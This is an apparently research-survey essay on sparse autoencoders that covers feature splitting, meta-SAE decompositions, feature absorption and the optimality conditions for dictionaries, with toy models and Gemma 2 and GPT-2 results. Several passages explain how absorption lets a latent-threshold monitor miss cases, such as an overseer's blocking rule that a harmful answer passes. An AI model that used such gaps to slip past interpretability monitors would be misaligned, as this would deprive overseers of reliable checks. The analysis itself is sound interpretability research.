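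To separate these, Leask and colleagues inserted single latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. The reconstruction error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rises if the smaller dictionary already covers it, because the reconstruction then counts it twice. In the three-neuron example, where a latent for French text fires at 2.0, inserting a copy of it would raise the squared error from 0.01 to 3.77. A latent that supplied the missing 0.1 in the first coordinate would lower the error to zero.

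Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers looked for a shortcut. They found that the effect of inserting a latent depends on how similar its decoder direction is to the closest direction in the smaller dictionary. They therefore call a latent with direction $d$ novel if

$$\max_j \cos(d, d_j) < \theta$$

where the $d_j$ are the smaller dictionary's directions, and otherwise call it a reconstruction latent. They set $\theta$ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and to 0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. Decoder directions were a reasonable stand-in for activations. Among pairs of GPT-2 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity.

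In the second GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) are novel compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary lowers its error by almost 10%. The full larger dictionary's error is 18% lower, so the novel latents alone provide roughly half of the improvement. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger dictionary's error is 0.29 higher.

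Some latents might look novel only because two training runs never give identical results. Leask and colleagues tested this by comparing dictionaries of the same size, and found that 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold. Retraining therefore explains only a small part of the 43%. But a concept may still be absent from a small dictionary by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared dictionaries of 32,768 latents that differed only in their random starting point, and found that some latents with good explanations were missing from one or the other.

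Leask and colleagues couldn't simply add reconstruction latents to the smaller dictionary, so they swapped them in. They linked each one to every old latent above the similarity threshold, then exchanged whole groups of linked latents. Nearly every swap lowered the number of active latents. They added the novel latents first and then made the swaps, which let them move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, through three sizes in between.

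Some groups contained one old latent and two narrower new ones, as in a simple split. In others, a new latent was similar to several old ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The nine latents describe the inputs more sparsely but contain no new information.

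The similarity threshold can misclassify such combinations. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, a direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each, just above the threshold of 0.7. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each, so it would count as novel even though the smaller dictionary could already express it. The 43% figure therefore probably overestimates the share of latents that represent concepts the smaller dictionary could not express.

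### Latents made of smaller parts

If latents in large dictionaries are often combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. An earlier post on the method, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, points out that latents from the same split have similar directions, which suggests that they share components. For example, if two latents are each an equal mix of a shared direction and a direction of their own, and all three directions are perpendicular, the latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

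Leask and colleagues looked for the components of latents by training a meta-SAE, an SAE that learns from another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One of the meta-latents in a latent for the Android operating system was for Californian cities.

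To test the decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The other four descriptions came from random latents, so roughly matching the topic was often enough to choose correctly. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it misses much of what distinguishes the latents.

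The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Much of the large dictionary is thus a recombination of a small one. The authors conclude that no single size gives a complete list of atomic features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no dictionary as large as those trained on Claude's activations. Their result also doesn't show that the network computes with the parts, since a direction can be a sum of others that the network never uses separately.

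Researchers can change how finely a dictionary divides a concept by adding a training penalty as well as by changing the dictionary's size. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes latents during training if they break down into others. On GPT-2 large, an ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too". With the penalty, separate latents appeared for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". The old latent had grouped two meanings that share only a spelling, so a rule that referred to it would not have had a single meaning to preserve.

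### Alternatives or corners of a shared space?

The latents that result from a split might be mutually exclusive, like species within a genus, or they might be corners of a shared space, as red, green and blue are for colours. In a shared space, most inputs are mixtures and the proportions matter, so a rule has to combine several latents, whereas it can use mutually exclusive latents one at a time.

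One way to tell whether latents are alternatives is to count how often they fire on the same token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this on GPT-2 small with seven dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents, and also on Gemma 2 2B. If two latents fired independently, with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they would fire together with probability $p_i p_j$. Many pairs fired together much less often than that, and some more often. Most latents were independent of the others, and a small fraction formed clusters. As the dictionaries grew, the clusters became fewer and smaller, so by this measure the latents looked more like alternatives.

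Some clusters of latents behaved like a shared space. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on "some of" and another on "all of", and both fire on phrases in between. As the activation of the first falls and that of the second rises, the text moves from "many of" towards "almost all of". But latents can also fire together because the text is ambiguous. Several latents represent different uses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "how tough this is", and more than one is active when it is unclear which use is meant.

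Nor does separate firing prove that the network has separate concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a feature with several dimensions must split into many latents if only a few may be active at once. Let the feature occupy $d$ dimensions, let at most $k < d$ latents describe it on any input, and let $t$ be the length of the activation and $\varepsilon$ the largest error allowed. The number of directions needed, $N$, then satisfies

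$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

for small errors, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so halving the error doubles this minimum. With seven evenly spaced directions, the worst point on the circle is about 26° from the nearest one, and the error there is 43% of the activation's length. With fourteen it is 22%. Three directions 120° apart would rebuild every point exactly if two latents could fire at once. A single circular feature can therefore look like a long list of exclusive categories.

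The days of the week are a useful test because they are mutually exclusive and have a circular order. In the GPT-2 series, a single weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary splits into latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent one. Other latents fire on several days. The direction of the original weekday latent is close to the average of the single-day directions.

A simple model of the geometry accounts for this average. Let $m$, $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the direction for day $j$ be

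$$d_j = a\,m + b\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\,u + \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\,v\right), \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

All seven days share the part $a\,m$, and their remaining parts lie on a ring. Averaging over the seven days cancels the ring parts and leaves $a\,m$, the direction of the general weekday latent. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, the cosine similarity is 0.86 between neighbouring days and 0.32 between days three steps apart. The decoder directions therefore preserve the order of the days after the split, even if only one day's latent fires at a time.

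There is evidence that networks use this ring. Dalili and Mahdavi found rings for days and months in the language model Mistral-7B, and moving an activation around a ring changed the model's probabilities for the names of days or months. Treating the seven latents as unrelated categories would miss this structure. The list of seven is enough for a rule about whether a text mentions a weekday, but a rule about whether two dates are close together needs the ring.

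The two readings also differ on what should happen as the dictionary keeps growing. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem assumes that the activations fill a whole patch of the feature's space. If weekdays were seven isolated points, seven latents could represent them exactly and splitting could stop there, but it would continue if the activations varied continuously around the ring. The months in Mistral-7B suggest that splitting can produce many more latents than there are names. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE latents for their response to the twelve month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the activation within this set. Some of the others may distinguish contexts, such as a date in a headline, so the number of latents alone does not show that the ring is continuous.

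### Which changes of ontology occur?

Some splits are clean, at least approximately. The uppercase and lowercase "L" latents and the single-day latents divide their old categories without overlap. A rule about weekdays therefore still applies unchanged to Monday and Tuesday.

Combinations such as "blue square" are also easier to translate than their tangled graph suggests. Every blue square is blue, so a rule about blue things applies to the three latents for blue shapes and to none of the other six. The nine latents refine both the colours and the shapes. A map that allowed each new latent only one parent would lose half of these links, because "blue square" would count as blue or as square but not both.

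Larger dictionaries also add concepts, such as earthquakes, although the network may have represented these all along.

None of these studies reports that a larger dictionary replaces the features of a smaller one wholesale. The gradual path from 768 to 12,288 latents on GPT-2 suggests that dictionaries of neighbouring sizes overlap too much for that to happen.

It is harder to tell whether boundaries are redrawn. Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split, and some new latents may have combined part of one old category with part of another. Comparing directions would not settle this, because a new latent can have a similar direction to an old one and still fire on many tokens where the old one did not. Researchers would have to measure the share of the new latent's tokens on which the old latent also fired. A share near 100% would point to a clean split or a combination. A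 share of 60% could mean a redrawn boundary, or an old latent that had failed to fire on some tokens in its own category.

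## Why does a general feature stop firing on some of its own cases?

A general latent can stop firing on some of its own cases because SAEs are trained with a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It arises when two features form a hierarchy, meaning that the child feature never occurs without the parent. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". An SAE could use a separate latent for each feature. But if the latent for "short" also adds the "starts with S" direction, the general latent can stay at zero, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

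### A toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model whose true features they had chosen. They gave four features perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0, the parent, occurs on 25% of inputs, and each of the other three on 5%. Every feature that occurs has strength 1, so the input is the sum of the directions of the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these inputs.

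When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, with one latent for each. In the next test, feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. In the new SAE, the latent for feature 0, the parent, fired when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, but not when both occurred. The latent for feature 1, the child, fired when feature 1 occurred and added the directions of both features to the reconstruction. The latents for the two independent features stayed the same.

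Only the parent latent's firing has changed. Its decoder direction still matches feature 0 perfectly, so comparing decoder directions would not reveal the problem.

The L1 penalty accounts for the change. With separate latents, the parent latent fires at strength 1 on 25% of inputs and the child's latent at strength 1 on 5%, so their average L1 is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. With absorption, the parent latent fires only on the 20% of inputs where feature 0 occurs alone. On the other 5%, the child's latent has to supply both directions, $w_0 + w_1$. Its decoder direction must have length 1, so it is $(w_0 + w_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The average L1 is now

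$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.271$$

This is about 10% lower, and the reconstruction is exact in both cases.

The parent latent now fires on only 80% of its cases, but it never fires wrongly, so its F1 score is still 0.89. Anyone labelling it from the texts on which it fires would see only correct examples.

More children would cause larger gaps in the parent latent's firing. If the parent had ten children that never occur together, each on 2% of inputs, the sparsity penalty would be $0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45$ with separate latents and $0.05 + 0.20\sqrt{2} \approx 0.333$ with absorption. Under absorption, the parent latent would fire on only a fifth of its cases. If the children covered every case, the parent latent would never fire, and the split would be complete. This suggests why larger dictionaries may absorb more, since they have room for latents that track rarer features.

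### Why more absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. Let $w_p$ and $w_c$ be the perpendicular unit directions of the parent and child features, and let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption. The two latents have these encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

$$e_p = w_p - \delta w_c, \quad d_p = w_p, \qquad e_c = w_c, \quad d_c = w_c + \delta w_p$$

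If only the parent feature is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child's latent at 0, which gives back $w_p$. If both are present, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$, because its encoder subtracts part of the child's direction. The child's latent fires at 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,w_p + (w_c + \delta w_p) = w_p + w_c$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty changes. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_1$ and alongside the child with probability $p_2$, the average L1 is $p_1 + p_2(2 - \delta)$. This average is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent doesn't fire on the child's cases at all.

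The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving. In the toy model, L1 would fall to 0.25 instead of 0.271. With the length fixed at 1, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the average L1 becomes

$$p_1 + p_2\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

The slope of this expression is $p_2\left(\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2} - 1\right)$, which is negative for every $\delta$, so the conclusion still holds. The proof only compares solutions of this form, and some other arrangement might have a lower loss. But training in the toy model did lead to full absorption.

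The pattern does not depend on the L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty and instead limits the average number of active latents. If the parent latent stays at zero, another latent can fire in its place and reduce the reconstruction error.

### Partial absorption

In the first toy model, every feature had a fixed strength. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, its latent often kept firing weakly alongside the child's. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when its feature occurred alone. The child's latent fired at 1.27. Because its decoder direction has length 1, the child's latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction at that activation, and the parent latent added the remaining 0.22. When the parent's true strength was only 0.75, the child's latent already supplied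 all of it, so the parent latent did not fire.

The child feature doesn't always have to imply the parent. In another version, the child (feature 1) occurred without the parent (feature 0) in 5% of its cases. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, in which the child's activation switches the parent off, from soft absorption, in which the child suppresses the parent more as its own activation grows. Both affect rules that rely on an activation threshold. If an overseer blocked every answer on which the parent latent fired above 0.5, an answer with both toy features at full strength would pass, because the parent latent would fire at only 0.22.

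### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to look for absorption in a real model. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and had it give the first letter of a new word. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 appears to track "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe detects the S in its activations. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it would be labeled "short" because it fires on variants of that word, such as "SHORT".

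The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction.

The researchers then ablated the latents one at a time, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

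Latent 1085 might have mattered because of some other property of the word. To rule this out, the researchers removed the S direction from it. For a decoder direction $d$ and a probe direction $p$ of length 1, this means replacing $d$ with

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

When they ablated what was left of the latent, the effect had disappeared. The "starts with S" component was therefore responsible.

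The network in this experiment still represents that "short" starts with S and still uses this to answer. But in the dictionary, the latent that causally affects the answer is now one whose label does not mention S. Ablating latent 6510 to remove the information that a word starts with S would therefore leave that information in place for "short".

Chanin and colleagues saw uneven effects of this kind when they tried to change the first letter the model gave for a word. They set the old letter's latent to zero and the new letter's latent to its usual strength. The edit worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so could other faults in the latents.

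Absorption changes an ontology by splitting a concept in two, with one part keeping the old name. "Starts with S" becomes "short" and "starts with S, except short", but the second latent is still labelled "starts with S". *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, illustrates the same problem with one latent for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. A rule about mammals that used only the second latent would miss pigs.

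In the toy model, the strength of the parent feature can still be recovered exactly from the latents. It is $z_p + z_c/\sqrt{2}$, where $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the activations of the parent's and the child's latents, and it equals 1 whether the parent feature occurs alone or with its child. An overseer who knew that the child's latent carried the parent's direction could therefore repair the rule, but they could not learn this from the labels.

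### How researchers measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues begin by finding a letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, so that a split into uppercase and lowercase latents does not count as absorption. They then collect the tokens that an ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. For each of these tokens, they estimate the effect of ablating each active latent. They count the token as absorbed if the largest effect is at least 1.0 greater than the next and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

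$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

This measure is deliberately conservative, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model moves the first-letter information to the position where it produces its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect after that.

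Karvonen and colleagues adapted the metric to cover every layer, partial absorption and absorption by several latents. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the benchmark also reports an "absorption fraction", which detects a parent latent that fires too weakly. The reliability of these scores is less clear. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited the benchmark's general quality metrics and found several of them noisy, but left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific failure.

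### Dictionary size and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured absorption in 36 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They required the absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction, rather than ablating latents. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 20 to 40 active per token, 22% to 32% of correctly classified tokens were absorbed, averaged over the 26 letters. The rate was at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE with 160 or more active latents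 per token.

The table shows four of the TopK SAEs. Its absorption rates pool tokens across all letters, so common letters count more than they do in the averages above. A latent counts as a child here if at least half of the tokens it fires on start with the letter in question.

| Latents | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Parent fires when a child does | Parent's precision | Parent's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
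| 4,000 | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Between the first two rows, the dictionary grows while the number of active latents stays the same. The parent latent becomes more precise, but it stops firing on so many of its cases that its F1 score falls from 0.68 to 0.39.

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption but makes the parent latent fire on more tokens that start with other letters. At an L0 of 160, these make up more than half of the tokens on which it fires. At 640, for each of about nine letters, it fires on at least half of the tokens that start with that letter. A rule that referred to this latent would miss few cases but would also apply to many it was not meant to cover.

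An SAE can also have a low absorption rate even when none of its latents represents a letter well. None of the ReLU SAEs absorbed more than 7.8% of tokens, but in the sparsest ones the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the rest.

In TopK SAEs, the parent latent usually fails to fire because other latents have higher values, whereas in the first toy model the parent's encoder subtracted the child's direction until nothing was left. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a child latent fired and the parent didn't. In SAEs that keep 20 latents, the parent's value before selection was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The parent usually ranked far below the cutoff. In SAEs that keep 80 or more latents, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

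### Are absorbing latents really children?

Zhang and colleagues dispute the usual account, in which the absorbing latent tracks a special case of the general concept. Of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found, none fired mainly within the parent latent's region. This is partly true by definition, since an absorbing latent fires where the parent does not. Their stronger evidence is that about half the tokens these latents fire on do not start with the letter in question.

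In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, for example, the main latent for tokens that start with S fails to fire on 682 such tokens in the test set. Another latent fires in its place on 486 of them, and latent 2108 alone accounts for 306. Latent 2108 tracks the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it fires on "stasis" and "STOR" but also on "estanding" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S.

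This makes it harder to repair a rule. An overseer could safely add the "short" latent to a rule about words that start with S. Adding latent 2108 would recover many missing cases, but it would change the boundary of the old concept, because 44% of the tokens it fires on would be wrong. The overseer would also have many latents to check. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter has about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them account for half of the absorbed tokens.

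A general latent can miss cases for reasons other than absorption. The main latent for B missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and another latent absorbed only one of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to the network, which represents the first letter of these words only weakly. A missed case alone therefore doesn't show that another latent has absorbed it.

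The parent latent may also never have matched the human concept. Many of the latents that best cover a letter fire when it appears near the start of a token, so the latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". An absorption rate measures departures from the researchers' label, which may differ from the concept the latent tracks.

### Does absorption extend beyond spelling?

Spelling is a convenient test because every word has a known first letter, and "starts with st" always implies "starts with s". Harm has no strict hierarchy like this, since a text about fraud may be an attempt at fraud or a warning against it, so a fraud latent need not be a child of a harm latent. The toy model in which the child occasionally occurred without its parent suggests that such concepts may show partial absorption instead of a complete gap.

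The spelling task also involves only one token at a time. A harmful request spans many tokens, and a general latent that fails to fire on one of them may fire on the next. We therefore can't use high absorption rates for letters to estimate how many harmful requests a latent would miss.

Some evidence comes from concepts other than letters. Zhang and colleagues compared word lists, such as weekdays, with broader groups, such as words about time. In 60% of the comparisons, the latent that best covered the list lay outside the one that best covered the group, compared with 13% for random selections of words from the same group. But general latents can also keep firing. The latents for Reuters and CNN fire mostly on tokens where a broader latent for news media also fires. The researchers looked for such overlapping pairs, so these examples don't show how often this happens.

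Zhang and colleagues measured absorption more directly by counting the tokens starting with a given letter on which a child latent fired and no parent latent did. Across the TopK SAEs, this count correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based measure. It needs no ablation, so researchers who have labels for an abstract concept could use it even without a simple question-and-answer task like the one for first letters.

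Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of words such as fruit, apple and banana in the small language model Pythia-160m, but they use "absorption" for something different. In their theory, an SAE may replace several children with their shared parent direction. Suppose $k$ children are present at once, each with a part of its own of squared length $\alpha^2$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$, while a single parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

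$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Here the finer concepts disappear into the general one, whereas in the spelling experiments the general latent loses cases to finer ones. The relation between parent and child directions followed the order the theory predicts on word families not used to develop the measure. This links a dictionary's structure to word meanings, but it does not measure how often a latent for fruit fails to fire on apples.

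## Does splitting reflect the network's concepts or the training objective?

Feature absorption shows that the sparsity penalty can change which inputs activate a latent even though the network stays the same. Splitting may have the same cause. If so, the finer latents in a larger dictionary reflect how researchers train SAEs and may reveal little about the network's own concepts.

Bricken and colleagues take the opposite view in their conjecture about "true features". If a growing dictionary only separates specific features that the network already has, splitting should stop once every feature has its own latent. Results on embedding models by Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues fit this view.

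William Dorrell argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the training objective produces splits even if the network represents general and specific concepts side by side. He builds on a 2024 argument by Demian Till that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of individual features. For example, a single latent for "the" in texts on topology could replace separate latents for "the" and for topology. On this account, the latents match the network's features less closely as the dictionary grows.

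### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both keep their latents

Dorrell studies an idealised SAE without an encoder, in which training can set the activations for each input to any nonnegative values. The loss is the same as before but with $2\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, and the decoder directions still have fixed length. He asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to it lowers this loss.

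Suppose one latent fires on all dogs and another on labradors, with an angle $\theta$ between their directions. Now lower the dog latent's activation by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labrador latent's, and add $\varepsilon$ times the dog direction to the labrador direction. The reconstruction stays the same, and the dog latent's average activation falls by $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{lab}}]$. The labrador direction has become longer by a factor of about $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta$, so bringing it back to length 1 raises the labrador latent's activation by that factor. The net saving is

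$$\varepsilon\,(1 - \cos\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{lab}}]$$

This is positive unless the two directions are identical. A parent and a child that remain distinct are therefore unstable.

The change is possible only because the dog latent is on whenever the labrador latent is. If the labrador latent sometimes fired at strength $M$ while the dog latent was at zero, the change would make the dog latent negative on those inputs. Preventing this would require raising the dog latent's activation by $\varepsilon M$ on every input. The decoder bias could cancel the effect on the reconstruction, but the higher activation would still add to the penalty. If $M$ is at least $(1-\cos\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{lab}}]$, the change no longer lowers the penalty overall.

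For any latent $d$ and any other latent $j$, the condition is

$$\min_{z_d = 0} \frac{z_j}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{z_d = 0} \frac{z_j}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which $d$ is off. The lower bound rules out latents that have similar directions and are never off together. Dorrell also gives a version for all latents at once. It is equivalent to

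$$1 - \cos\theta_d \in \operatorname{conv}\left\{\frac{z}{\mathbb{E}[z]} \;:\; z_d = 0\right\}$$

Here $\cos\theta_d$ contains the cosine similarities between $d$ and every latent, and the division is done separately for each latent. "conv" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points. The condition means that while one latent is off, the others must still vary widely enough.

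Suppose 10% of inputs mention dogs and 2% mention labradors, every activation is 1, and the two directions are perpendicular. The labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, so the maximum is 0. This is less than $1-\cos\theta = 1$, so the condition fails. After absorption, one latent fires on the 8% of inputs that mention other dogs, and the labrador latent fires only while that latent is off. The maximum is now $1/0.02 = 50$, so the pair easily meets the condition.

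Splitting, like absorption, turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. It replaces the dog latent with a latent for each breed. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the other breeds".

A dictionary with no "labrador" latent also fails to preserve the general dog concept. A related condition on the reconstruction error implies that its dog latent must absorb part of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. The broad latent in a small dictionary may therefore not match the network's general feature.

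### Genuine categories are stable too

Categories such as "mammal" and "fish" never apply to the same animal, and Dorrell shows that latents for them are usually stable. Let category $j$ occur with probability $q_j$, and suppose that on some inputs none of them occurs. The latent for category $k$ satisfies the condition if and only if

$$\sum_{j \ne k} q_j\,(1 - \cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the left side is the combined probability of the other categories, which is always below 1. If every category occurs on less than half of the inputs, the condition holds for any arrangement of directions, because $1-\cos\theta$ is never more than 2. So if a network divides animals into exclusive kinds, an SAE can recover them. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' view that some fine latents match fine features.

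A network with a hierarchy of features and a network with only exclusive categories can produce the same SAE dictionary. Suppose one network has a "dog" feature with direction $w_1$ and a "labrador" feature with direction $w_2$. Its activation is $w_1$ for most dogs and $w_1 + w_2$ for labradors. A second network has no general dog feature, only two exclusive categories, which it represents by the vectors $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$. The activations are identical, so no SAE trained on them alone can distinguish the networks. Any difference lies in what later layers do with the vectors. Dorrell therefore argues that split SAE latents do not show that a network lacks hierarchies.

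### Tests on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He ran the SAE on about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages which also supplied the SAE's training text. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violations. He also tested each of the 25 latents closest to violating the condition against sets of up to 100 others and found no violations.

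Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to German and French Wikipedia and to computer code, but not when he applied it to English Wikipedia. There were 146 violating pairs at layer 4 of the network and 22 at layer 6. For example, one latent fires on foreign expressions in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that it is active whenever a latent for grammatical words such as "as" and "like" is. The grammatical latent therefore becomes its child, although the two mostly fire separately on English text.

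Zhang and colleagues offer a way to describe this change. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. If $\theta$ is now the set for a broad latent and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the latents that replace it, splitting means

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \quad (j \ne l)$$

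Absorption means that the set of inputs that activate the parent latent misses part of the child concept. Both definitions depend on which inputs are considered. The foreign-expression latent and the grammatical latent have nearly disjoint sets on English text, but on French text one set contains the other, even though the SAE is the same. An overseer who infers the hierarchy of latents from English text could therefore have the wrong hierarchy for French.

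Zhang and colleagues also distinguish three degrees to which a model can learn a concept. Detection requires some latent, or some group of latents firing together, to cover all the concept's cases. Separation requires that latent or group to also exclude the other inputs in the data, and approximation requires it to exclude inputs unlike any in the data as well. After a clean split, even detection of the old concept fails, because no single latent covers it and requiring several to fire together only narrows the set of inputs covered. An overseer has to combine the finer latents with "or" instead of "and" to get the concept back.

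Dorrell's clean result on English text is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs might suggest. The upper bound depends on a maximum, so a pair can pass because of a single token on which the child fires without the parent. In the example above, the labrador latent would need to reach only 0.02 once while the dog latent was off, perhaps on a mention of the Canadian region of Labrador. Few real concepts nest perfectly, so many loose hierarchies would satisfy the condition. But loose hierarchies can still produce partial absorption, so passing does not guarantee that both latents work properly.

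The tests also can't show that GPT-2 contained hierarchies that SAE training hid, since nobody knows GPT-2's true features. Dorrell acknowledges that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, that they describe idealised dictionary learning without a particular encoder, and that he tested them only on pairs and selected groups of latents. All the SAEs he tested used an L1 penalty.

### Does the splitting ever stop?

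If dictionary size is unlimited, the best dictionary under the idealised objective needs at most one active latent per input. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same input, a single latent pointing straight at that input gives the same reconstruction with less total activation. Inputs that differ only in strength lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the decoder bias, so they can share a latent. In this limit, splitting continues until each ray of data has its own latent.

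Dorrell also derives the point at which another latent no longer helps:

$$\max_i \left\|x^{[i]} - \hat{x}^{[i]}\right\|_2 \le \lambda$$

where $x^{[i]}$ is the $i$-th input. To see why, suppose the reconstruction of one input misses by a distance $r$. A new latent that points along the error and fires only on this input, at a small strength $a$, lowers the squared error by about $2ra$ and adds $2\lambda a$ to the penalty. It lowers the loss only if $r$ is greater than $\lambda$. If the existing latents are also at a local optimum, a dictionary that passes this test is the best possible at any size.

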